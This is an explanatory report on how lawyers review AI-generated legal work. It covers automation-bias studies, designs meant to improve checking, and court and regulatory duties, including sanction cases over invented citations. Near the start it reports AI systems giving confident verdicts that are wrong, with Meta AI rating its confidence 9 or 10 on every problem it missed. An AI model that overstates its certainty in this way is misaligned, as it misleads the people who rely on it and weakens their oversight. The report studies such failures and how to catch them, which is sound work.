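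John and colleagues also tested whether an AI system's stated confidence could warn readers of errors. They gave 60 short contract law problems to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI, and asked each system for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. Meta AI got 19 problems wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on all 19, so a reader who trusted high scores would have missed every error. ChatGPT got 7 wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on 4 of them. The instructions told each system to answer as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated the scores, but lawyers often ask for firm answers too.

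All three systems did worst on the ten problems about specific performance, an area of Indian law that a 2018 amendment had changed. Meta AI got only five of them right. A student who had learned to look for invented cases would not have caught most of these mistakes, because an answer based on the old rule can cite real authorities. Experience with one kind of AI error may teach people to check only for that kind.

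### Would practising lawyers do better?

Schwarcz considers his students good stand-ins for first- or second-year associates. He expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI because they spend much of their time judging other people's drafts and looking for omissions. The findings on radiologists partly support this, since the most experienced resisted wrong suggestions far better than the novices did. Reasoning ability may help too. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who did better on a short reasoning test were more likely to reject the assistant's wrong answers and correct them.

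Practising lawyers also have more at stake than students offered a cash prize, and a colleague often reviews their work before it leaves the firm. Neither the trials nor the puzzles included a second reader, although a partner's review adds less if the partner relies on the associate's check.

In other respects, the students had an easier task than lawyers do. Their sources fitted into 12 pages, so they could read everything. The researchers had already put the relevant law in the packet, so the students didn't have to find the leading case. In the 2026 trial, the AI group had explicit instructions to check, knew that somebody would grade the work, and had no emails to answer. They used the tool for only one session, so they couldn't develop a habit of trusting it over months. They also had no client waiting for the advice or asking the follow-up question that sometimes exposes a gap in it.

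The students' tasks were also short, which could have made their results better or worse than lawyers' results. A lawyer who spends three weeks on a case may notice on the second day an error she missed on the first, but by then she may also have forgotten which sentences came from the AI and need checking.

The public tracker of court matters with AI hallucinations shows that practising lawyers do miss errors. A detection rate cannot be calculated from it, because nobody knows in how many filings lawyers corrected AI-generated citations in time.

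### An experiment with practising lawyers

None of the trials described here put known errors in front of practising lawyers and counted how many they caught. The citation study discussed earlier planted errors in real briefs but had AI agents look for them, and the Minnesota trials had people review AI output without planting errors in it. Schwarcz told an interviewer that he would love to test seasoned attorneys but lacks the money. He thinks he would need at least 100 or so for about three hours each, which would cost about $90,000 at $300 an hour.

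In a useful experiment, researchers would thoroughly check a real product's output, add errors of their own, and give it to lawyers to review. The errors should include an invented case, a real case that doesn't support the point, an outdated rule and a missed issue. In contract review, researchers could easily create a missed issue by deleting one item from a correct list of departures from the playbook. The lawyer would then have the full contract and an incomplete list, as with the sales ban in the NDA. The researchers would record the share of each kind of error that lawyers caught, how long the review took, and how often lawyers changed something that was correct. They could then have a second lawyer review half of the work to measure how much that helps.

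The researchers should also vary the error rate, because the main question is whether lawyers check less when a product is usually right. Testing low error rates is expensive because it takes many more reviews to measure detection precisely. Suppose 100 lawyers each review ten documents. If 20% of the documents contain an error, the lawyers face 200 errors, and the researchers can estimate the detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. If 2% contain one, the lawyers face only 20 errors, and the margin grows to about 22 points, so a measured rate of 50% could mean a true rate of 30% or 70%. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to use AI advice that is wrong far more often than a good product would be, as Shaw and Nave did.

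The single-failure experiment of 1996 suggests a cheaper design. Each lawyer could review 50 short contract summaries containing one error, a realistic rate of 2%, with the error's position varied from lawyer to lawyer. With 100 lawyers, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. At five minutes per summary, each lawyer would need a little over four hours, and their time would cost about $125,000 in total. Harvey and Legora each raised at least $200 million in a single funding round in 2026, so either could easily afford the study.

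## Which review designs help people catch more errors?

A law firm has little control over how often an AI product is wrong, but it can change how its lawyers review the output. Researchers have tested several ways to make people check AI output more carefully, mostly on students and online volunteers doing short tasks.

### Warnings

Many AI products display a warning that the output may be wrong. The warning is meant to make users trust the product less and therefore check it more. It takes seconds to read.

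Researchers at Boston University tried a more specific warning, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. They told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI at mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, said the message was "overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks".

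The study measured whether students checked, which is only a first step towards catching errors. Still, it suggests that a lawyer who has heard about invented cases may check a memo's citations but skip the dates because she assumes software gets dates right.

General warnings have done worse. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to diagnose three cases, then showed them feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the feedback carried a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time when it did not. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was not clearly right or wrong. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it.

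Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied 1,223 people in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. A warning in advance lowered people's trust in AI in general but did not reduce how much a particular false article influenced their reasoning. A short disclaimer had no effect.

Long training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

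If a firm does use warnings, the Boston results support attaching them to a particular task. For example, a marked-up NDA could appear beside the warning "This tool does not look for terms outside the playbook", so the lawyer would know to check for those terms.

### Asking for the lawyer's own answer first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people. In one, people made their own decision first. In another, they had to wait for the AI's advice, and in the third, they saw the advice only if they requested it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary AI explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

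Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give AI in decision-making, notes that forcing may worsen automation bias in some settings.

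Answering first doesn't always protect people from automation bias. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants classified images of people as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed. The medical students also answered first but seldom changed their minds. They were working in their own subject, which may explain part of the difference.

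For a contract, the strictest version would have the lawyer read the NDA before she sees the agent's changes. She would probably find the sales ban, because nothing on the page would suggest which clauses were safe to skip. But she would spend the full ten minutes, and the agent would save her only the drafting. A lighter version suits research better. Before she opens the memo, she lists the authorities she expects to find in it. This takes a minute or two and shows her whether the memo omits any case she already knows.

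*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant experiment for lawyers who approve an agent's plan, because it tested forcing on AI plans. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated the fault. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

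People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore well supported only in comparison with the what-if question.

When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question appeared to make people less accurate than no question at all, and people appeared to do better on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones. Both findings reverse the raw results. They would make sense if the analysis accidentally predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case it would favour the assumptions question. Without a correction or a repeat of the experiment, the analysis is weak evidence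 either way.

Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questions seem to add little effort. Participants found the what-if question more helpful although it did worse, so a vendor that chose between the two questions by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one.

The assumptions question fits the NDA example well. A lawyer who has to write down what the playbook comparison assumes may well write that the playbook covers everything important, and she could then widen the review beyond it.

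### Links to the exact source

A link to the source passage makes an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link from a renewal date to its clause easily meets that condition, but a paragraph explaining why a precedent applies usually doesn't, because the lawyer still has to read the case.

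Citation links can also raise people's trust in an answer when nobody opens them. In 2025 Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A product could avoid part of this problem by showing the source passage beside each claim, so people can read it without clicking.

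Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, according to *AI Watchdog*. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed less accurately after seeing a biased model's output, and explanations did not fully correct this. A legal memo is largely explanation, so a lawyer reviewing one can't avoid this risk by ignoring the explanation.

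No link leads to something the AI left out, such as the sales ban.

### Highlights, flags and lists of what is missing

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared forms of AI help in *Building a Better Lawyer*, a Harvard discussion paper. They had 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. The students received a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both or neither.

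Students without AI took just over 22 minutes on average, and highlighting alone cut that by about 30%, to just under 16 minutes. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both were slower than those with only highlighting, although the evidence for this difference is weak. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

These results concern speed. The researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, a standard that 58 out of 100 met. Students never saw a bad summary, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting helps people catch AI errors or makes them miss errors. Two of the four researchers work at Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which the same kind of highlighting cut the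 time two legal editors needed to review a summary from 148 seconds to 83. The editors also trusted the summaries more, which is good only if the summaries were accurate.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a tool for finding errors and omissions in these summaries. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines each. A language model lists every key fact in the transcript, with page and line numbers. The tool then compares the summary with the list and marks each fact as fully covered, partly covered or missing. It also checks whether the cited passages support each claim. In one example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gives the amount but doesn't say that the policy was life insurance,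 so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

With the prototype built by Farzi and colleagues, the reviewer gets a list of facts missing from a transcript summary and decides which ones matter, instead of rereading the transcript to find them. A language model writes the list, so a reviewer who relies on it will not see a fact that both the list and the summary omit. Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype on users, so they have no measure of how many omissions it helps people catch. Nextpoint, a legal technology company that employs one of them, supported the work.

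Confidence flags mark the passages the AI is least sure about. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had an AI search tool begin some answers to medical questions with wording such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Flags help only if the AI is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. In the Indian study described earlier, Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on every problem it got wrong.

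Flags can also make unflagged text look safe, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested software that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, and one participant worried that the highlights could have this effect. Suppose a lawyer catches 70% of a document's errors when she reads all of it without flags. With flags, she catches 90% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others. If the flags cover 60% of the errors, she catches 58% overall. She does at least as well with flags only if they cover 75% or more of the errors.

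Nielsen and colleagues report some evidence against the concern that highlighting leads people to neglect the rest of a document. In a parallel study with the same students, highlighting did not change how they divided their reading time between the parts of a document. But the students had to answer detailed questions about each complaint, which gave them a reason to read the rest that a lawyer working through a queue may not have.

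### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. Planted errors expose reviewers to faults more often, give them feedback they seldom get in real work, and make it possible to measure how many they catch.

The best evidence for the method comes from visual search, where people tend to miss rare targets. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter this prevalence effect. Several attempts failed, but short retraining periods worked when targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. Afterwards, people kept up a better standard even though targets were rare and they got no feedback.

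A legal department could copy that design without affecting live work. Before starting on a queue of NDAs, a lawyer would review a few short practice extracts, half of them faulty, and see the answers immediately. This might take five or ten minutes a session. Contracts take longer to search than images, so the benefit may be smaller. Shaw and Nave found that rewards and feedback doubled the rejection of wrong AI answers, which suggests that something similar can work with text, although their experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rewards.

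Planting errors in live work gives a more accurate measurement, because the lawyer doesn't know when she is being tested. If a firm plants 40 errors in 1,000 documents and each takes five minutes to deal with, the test costs $1,000 at $300 an hour. If 2% of the documents contain a real error and the detection rate rises from 40% to 60%, four fewer errors get through, which saves $20,000 if each missed error costs $5,000. The software must remove every planted error before the work leaves the department, whether or not the lawyer caught it, so that the firm doesn't file a fake case with a court.

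Lawyers may resent secret tests, particularly if managers use the results to rank them. A firm would probably get more cooperation if it announced the practice, showed each lawyer her own results first, and used the totals to adjust workloads.

### A second reviewer

A second reader can catch errors the first missed, but two people often miss the same ones. In 1999 Raymond Panko had 60 students look for errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. Groups would have found about 95% if each member's chance of finding an error were independent of the others', but some errors are hard for everyone, so adding similar readers helps less.

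A second review can also cost more than it saves. At a 3% error rate, a first reviewer who catches 70% of errors leaves errors in 0.9% of documents. If each error costs $5,000, a second ten-minute review that costs $50 and catches 70% of the remaining errors saves an average of $31.50 per document. It saves money overall only if an error costs more than about $7,900, assuming the remaining errors are no harder to find than those in the first review.

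Firms can get more from a second reviewer by giving her a different task from the first. One lawyer could check what the memo says while the other, who has not seen it, spends 20 minutes searching for the leading authorities. The draft can't mislead the second lawyer, and her search is aimed at omissions, the type of error the first lawyer is least likely to notice.

### Sampled audits

In an audit, a lawyer thoroughly re-reviews a random sample of finished work. An audit catches few errors directly, because most faulty documents fall outside the sample. It is mainly useful for estimating how many errors the normal process lets through.

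Audits need larger samples than most people would guess. If 2% of a department's automatically handled NDAs are wrong, a lawyer must audit about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, this takes 25 hours. At 20 NDAs a month, the audit takes seven and a half months, and by then the vendor may have changed the underlying model several times. Auditing 150 contracts quickly after each model change is more informative than spreading them over most of a year.

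It helps to check a larger share of the work where errors do more harm. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches researchers to check every reference that a model writes from memory, but only a 25% sample of the facts that a tool extracts from a paper, with every type of fact represented. The paper doesn't test this rule. For NDAs, a legal department might audit one in four of the contracts that the other side drafted and one in fifty of those on its own template.

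The auditor has to start from the contract. If she starts from the agent's list of changes, she will repeat the reviewer's mistake and miss the sales ban too.

### Review by another AI system

A second AI system can check everything quickly and without getting tired. The strongest evidence comes from software. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false problems. Google's planning critic, described earlier, had a more modest effect, reducing task failures by 9.5%.

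In legal work, AI reviewers are most useful when the answer is in a document they can open. One example is the agent that found 95.2% of altered quotations. A firm could run such a check on every brief before a lawyer reads it.

The second system may share the first one's mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models. The deposition prototype uses one Claude model to write the summaries and another to evaluate them, so both could misread a passage of testimony in the same way.

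People may also review less carefully when a machine has already checked the work. Suppose a lawyer working alone catches 70 out of 100 errors. An AI reviewer misses 40 of the 100 because it has the same weaknesses as the first system, and it catches 90% of the other 60, or 54. If the lawyer now trusts the result and catches only 40% of the remaining 46, about 28 errors get through, compared with 30 when the lawyer worked alone.

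Two experiments outside law suggest further drawbacks. MIT News reports that people who relied on AI to verify facts for a month got worse at detecting misinformation without it. PsyPost describes an experiment with 2,159 people in which ChatGPT's fact-checks could reduce trust in accurate headlines. A lawyer might likewise strike out a sound clause because the second system wrongly flagged it. This matters most when the two systems give conflicting results, because she then has to choose between them, and a note that reads only "possible error" gives her little help.

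### What each checkpoint can catch

These results suggest adding different things at different checkpoints. The last column of the table lists what a product would have to record for a firm to tell whether the review works.

| Checkpoint | Errors a lawyer can catch there | Errors she will probably miss | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| She directs each step | Wrong or unsupported findings on the points she asked about | Issues she never asked about | Her questions, the sources she opened, her corrections |
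| Approval of a plan | A missing step, the wrong documents, too narrow a playbook | Mistakes the agent makes later | Whether she opened and changed the plan; catch rate on plans with a step removed |
| Review of a finished draft | Wrong edits, misquotations, unsupported claims | Clauses the agent left alone, missing authorities | Sources opened, unmarked text viewed, edits; catch rate on drafts with a correct edit deleted |
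| Supervision queue | Answers that conflict with the summary | Errors that the summary repeats | Time per item, how often she opened the original, catch rate early and late in a session |
| Exception-based review | Errors in the cases the system sends her | Every error in the other cases | Share of planted errors that reach her, share she then catches, audits of the rest |
| Automatic handling within limits | None before the answer goes out | Every individual error, until an audit | Audit results by type of contract and by model version |

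For finished contract drafts, the idea behind the deposition tool could help more than another warning. The product would list every clause and mark it as changed, matching the playbook, or absent from it. The clause with the sales ban would appear in the last group, even if the software did not flag it as unusual. An NDA contains many harmless clauses that playbooks don't cover, so the list might add several minutes, but the lawyer would spend them on text that nobody has compared with anything.

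Supervision queues need the most help because their reviewers have the least time and the most repetitive work. Practice items before each session and planted errors during it address both problems, and a reviewer's catch rate late in the session would show when to stop. Exception-based review depends much more on audits of the cases the system did not send to a reviewer.

### Which records show that a review worked

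Short review times are better evidence of a bad review than long ones are of a good review. Reading a 2,000-word NDA at 250 words a minute takes eight minutes, so a lawyer who approved it after 45 seconds did not read it all. A lawyer who had it open for 20 minutes may have spent some of that time on other work.

Records of opened sources have the same limitation, though a lawyer is less likely to open a source by accident. If a record shows that a lawyer opened 3 of 25 cited cases, a partner can see which 22 still need checking.

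When a lawyer changes nothing in an AI draft, the draft may be very good or the lawyer may not have read it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measuring how similar a person's text is to the AI's, which has the same ambiguity. Patterns of behaviour may be better evidence of overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of the logs of 77 people who worked with an AI that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs, skipped reading the task first and kept going back to the AI. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and moved through the material in small steps. A legal product could record similar patterns, but pasting alone would not show overreliance, because lawyers also paste whole paragraphs from sound precedents.

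Asking lawyers whether they checked AI output is the weakest measure of review. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students reported verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge its accuracy. One student accepted a wrong answer to an unfamiliar tax law question and concluded that judging AI output requires knowledge of the field.

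The catch rate on planted errors measures detection directly, and it also allows an estimate of the errors that nobody found:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate on planted errors.

If a lawyer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%. If she also finds 9 real errors in the same documents, they probably contained about 15, and she missed about 6. With only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, so the real total could be between 11 and 23. To get a useful figure, a department would need several months of results or combined results from several lawyers.

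The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Invented cases are easy to plant and catch, so a vendor that planted only those would report a very high catch rate. A lawyer who catches 18 of 20 invented cases but only 4 of 20 missing issues has an average catch rate of 55%, which is far from her rate for either type of error. A department should record a separate rate for each type and plant omissions by deleting correct findings from the AI's work.

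## What do courts and regulators require, and what have their cases shown?

Courts and regulators generally require lawyers to check AI output but let them decide how. Most don't ask law firms to measure how many errors their lawyers catch, and a judge learns how well a lawyer checked only if an error surfaces. Vendors have fewer duties, and the main law that requires them to design for human oversight doesn't cover most of the products that law firms buy.

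### How much checking American rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state makes and enforces its own rules for lawyers, though most base them on the ABA's model. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much she should check depends on the tool and the task. Williams points out that a lawyer may check less if prior experience gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

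The ABA opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises many long contracts. A lawyer who has compared some of the summaries with the contracts and found them accurate does not necessarily have to read the remaining contracts. The ABA does not specify how many she should check. If she compares 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 2%, she would need to check about 150 and find no mistakes. Many lawyers would probably stop at 20 and believe they had tested the tool adequately.

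Lawyers have less room to check only a sample of AI output when they file in court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, as far as she knows after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. Courts judge that inquiry objectively, as of when she signs, so an honest belief that the cited cases were real does not protect her. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told lawyers who use AI to examine the accuracy of every citation. This is compatible with the ABA's advice, since a brief with 25 citations is short enough to check in full, while a set of 2,000 contracts may not be.

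The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. The order also contains a model rule that each court may adopt, which requires anyone who uses AI to "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did so, and the court may sanction them if they did not.

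In a notice to lawyers, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) says the new rule requires careful review, but the order requires it only in courts that have adopted the model rule. The practical difference is fairly small, because anyone who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous argument. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the committee behind the rule saw disclosure of AI use as unnecessary because these duties plainly cover AI-assisted papers. A judge may still ask later whether a lawyer used AI.

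Other American courts have chosen different rules. In 2023 Judge Christopher Boyko, of the federal court in northern Ohio, banned the use of AI to prepare filings in his cases. A 2026 rule change in a southern state (apparently Florida, judging by the case number's format) requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Filers must therefore do more than check that each case exists, because a real case with a false quotation is not accurately cited.

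These rules mostly address commission errors. A lawyer could file a brief that overlooks the leading case and still comply with New York's model rule, because the brief contains nothing fabricated. The ABA's model conduct rules require a lawyer to tell the court about directly adverse controlling authority that the other side has not disclosed, but only if she knows of it. If she and the AI both missed the case, she has not broken that rule, though she may have failed in her general duty of competence. The New York City Bar Association's 2024 opinion, which Williams describes, comes closest to addressing such omissions by advising lawyers to supplement AI research with human research.

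### England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Its code of conduct requires them to work competently, and solicitors who supervise others remain accountable for the work of those they supervise. These duties apply whether a trainee or an AI product wrote the first draft.

In June 2025, the High Court considered lawyers' use of AI for research in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and a second case heard alongside it. In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited by the claimant's side did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his own client. The judges warned that lawyers who do not check AI research risk punishments ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings. They also concluded that guidance alone was not enough, told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and said that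 future hearings would examine whether they had.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first AI-driven law firm in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The SRA said the system would not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination, and would take each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's work, and its insurance protects clients.

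A professional regulator influenced the design of Garfield, a legal AI product. Removing case law eliminates the most notorious error, so no reviewer has to watch for it. Client approval is a weaker safeguard. A plumber chasing an unpaid invoice can confirm the amount and the customer's name, but he probably can't tell whether the claim relies on the wrong legal ground, so he may not know when to use his authority to stop the step.

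The SRA could consider these features because Garfield is a law firm. Harvey and Legora sell software to law firms, so the SRA can discipline a firm for how it uses their products but does not license the products.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

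Whether the article covers a legal product depends on who uses it and for what. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also includes similar systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A research tool for judges would therefore normally count as high-risk. Software that only anonymises judgments or handles a court's administrative work would not.

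The same research assistant is not high-risk when a law firm uses it to advise a client, because the firm is not a judicial authority. Contract review, drafting and intake products for law firms and companies also fall outside this category. A legal department may still own a system that is high-risk for another reason, such as a tool that screens job applicants.

A system's category depends largely on the provider's stated purpose, so a vendor can keep its product off the list by selling it for use by law firms only. If a court then used it to help decide cases, the court might take on the provider's duties. Oddly, an arbitrator who is also a practising lawyer could ask the same product the same legal question for a client and for an award, and only the second use would resemble the one on the list.

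The EU has postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Vendors do not have to comply with Article 14 until December 2027, even for a judge's research assistant.

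Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of two. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people but have no matching duty on automation bias, although workload and motivation contribute to it. For example, even an excellent review screen may not prevent the bias in a court whose judges have two minutes per case. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that a design that encourages over-reliance does not make a system high-risk.

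General instructions and warnings do little to prevent over-reliance, so awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. A provider might satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a training slide. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, so that the requirements for compliance would change with the evidence.

### Why bias in an overseer is hard to prove

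Laux and Ruschemeier explain that an authority enforcing Article 14 would find it difficult to show that an overseer was biased, because nobody may know what the unbiased outcome would have been. Suppose a judge follows an AI system's suggestion in 95 out of 100 cases. If the system is right 95 times and she rejects only the 5 wrong suggestions, her reliance is perfect. If it is right 80 times, she has accepted at least 15 wrong suggestions. Her acceptance rate is 95% either way, so to distinguish these situations an authority would need to know the right answer in each case, which lawyers often disagree about.

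When a judge's wrong decision matches an AI's wrong suggestion, that is only weak evidence that the suggestion caused the mistake, because the judge might have made it alone. Shaw and Nave could distinguish the AI's influence from people's own errors because they had a comparison group without AI and questions with known answers. A regulator has neither in a real court. It could more easily test the system's design by giving several judges prepared cases with a planted wrong suggestion and comparing their decisions with those of judges who receive no suggestion. The provider could run the same test before selling the system.

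American courts avoid this difficulty in cases about invented citations. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist cannot have read it. The judge therefore does not have to find out why she failed to check or what she believed about the software.

### Duties on the lawyer and duties on the vendor

The table applies the main rules to the NDA with the hidden sales ban.

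| Rule | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Would it apply to the NDA review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Lawyers, as advice | Understand the tool and check in proportion to tool and task | Yes |
| Rule 11 | Whoever signs a filing in a US federal civil case | Make a reasonable inquiry first | No, because it is not a filing |
| New York's model rule | Whoever uses AI for a court paper, where a court has adopted the rule | Review carefully and exclude invented material | No, because it is not a court paper |
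| SRA code of conduct | Solicitors and law firms in England and Wales | Work competently and supervise effectively | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system for effective oversight | No, because contract review for a company is not high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people | No, for the same reason |

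Only the lawyer's general professional duties apply to the NDA, and a regulator is unlikely to discipline her over one missed clause. The vendor that chose the default settings has no duty under any of these rules, and its contract limits what the customer can recover. The EU's new product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged private property, so a company could not use it to recover lost sales.

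There are good reasons to put the main duty on the lawyer. She knows what the document is for, and a client or judge can hold one identifiable person responsible. A vendor cannot foresee every use of a general drafting tool.

Some errors, however, are much easier for the vendor to catch. A vendor can write one program that compares every quotation in a draft with the text of the cited case, while a duty on lawyers makes thousands of people repeat the check by hand. A vendor that owns a case-law database already has the text. Rules could require vendors to run this check by default without relieving lawyers of their own duty.

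### Two signatures and no check

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases, four in the city's filings and two in the plaintiff's. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer drafted and signed the filings, and the local lawyer who sponsored her appearance in the court also signed them. None of the four lawyers had checked the citations.

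Kathryn Williams, a partner at her firm, drafted the city's filings. The firm's policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software independently, and most of the legal education courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. The court found that she knew the software was not designed to cover Mississippi law and used it anyway. The policy did not prevent the error, and the court treated her disregard of the policy as evidence of bad faith.

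She argued that the legal propositions in her filings were correct even though the cases were fake. Judge Sharion Aycock gave her no credit for that and quoted another court that had called it "a stroke of pure luck". The AI policy at the firm of the local lawyer on the other side failed in a different way. That lawyer did not use AI herself and did not know that her co-counsel did, so she discussed the drafts without looking up the cases.

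Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case on 8 June 2026. She barred the two drafters from her district for two years, fined them $3,500 and $2,500, and fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. She also ordered Kathleen Wilson, who drafted the plaintiff's filing and whose firm had no AI policy, to take a course on AI, because Wilson was the only AI user who had not already attended one.

Wilson apologised to the court at a hearing on 20 January 2026. According to the order, she then filed two documents containing invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case in mid-March, and the bankruptcy court sanctioned her in April. One lawyer's relapse is little evidence about lawyers in general, but it shows that a lawyer can know the risk, have faced a judge over it, and still not check.

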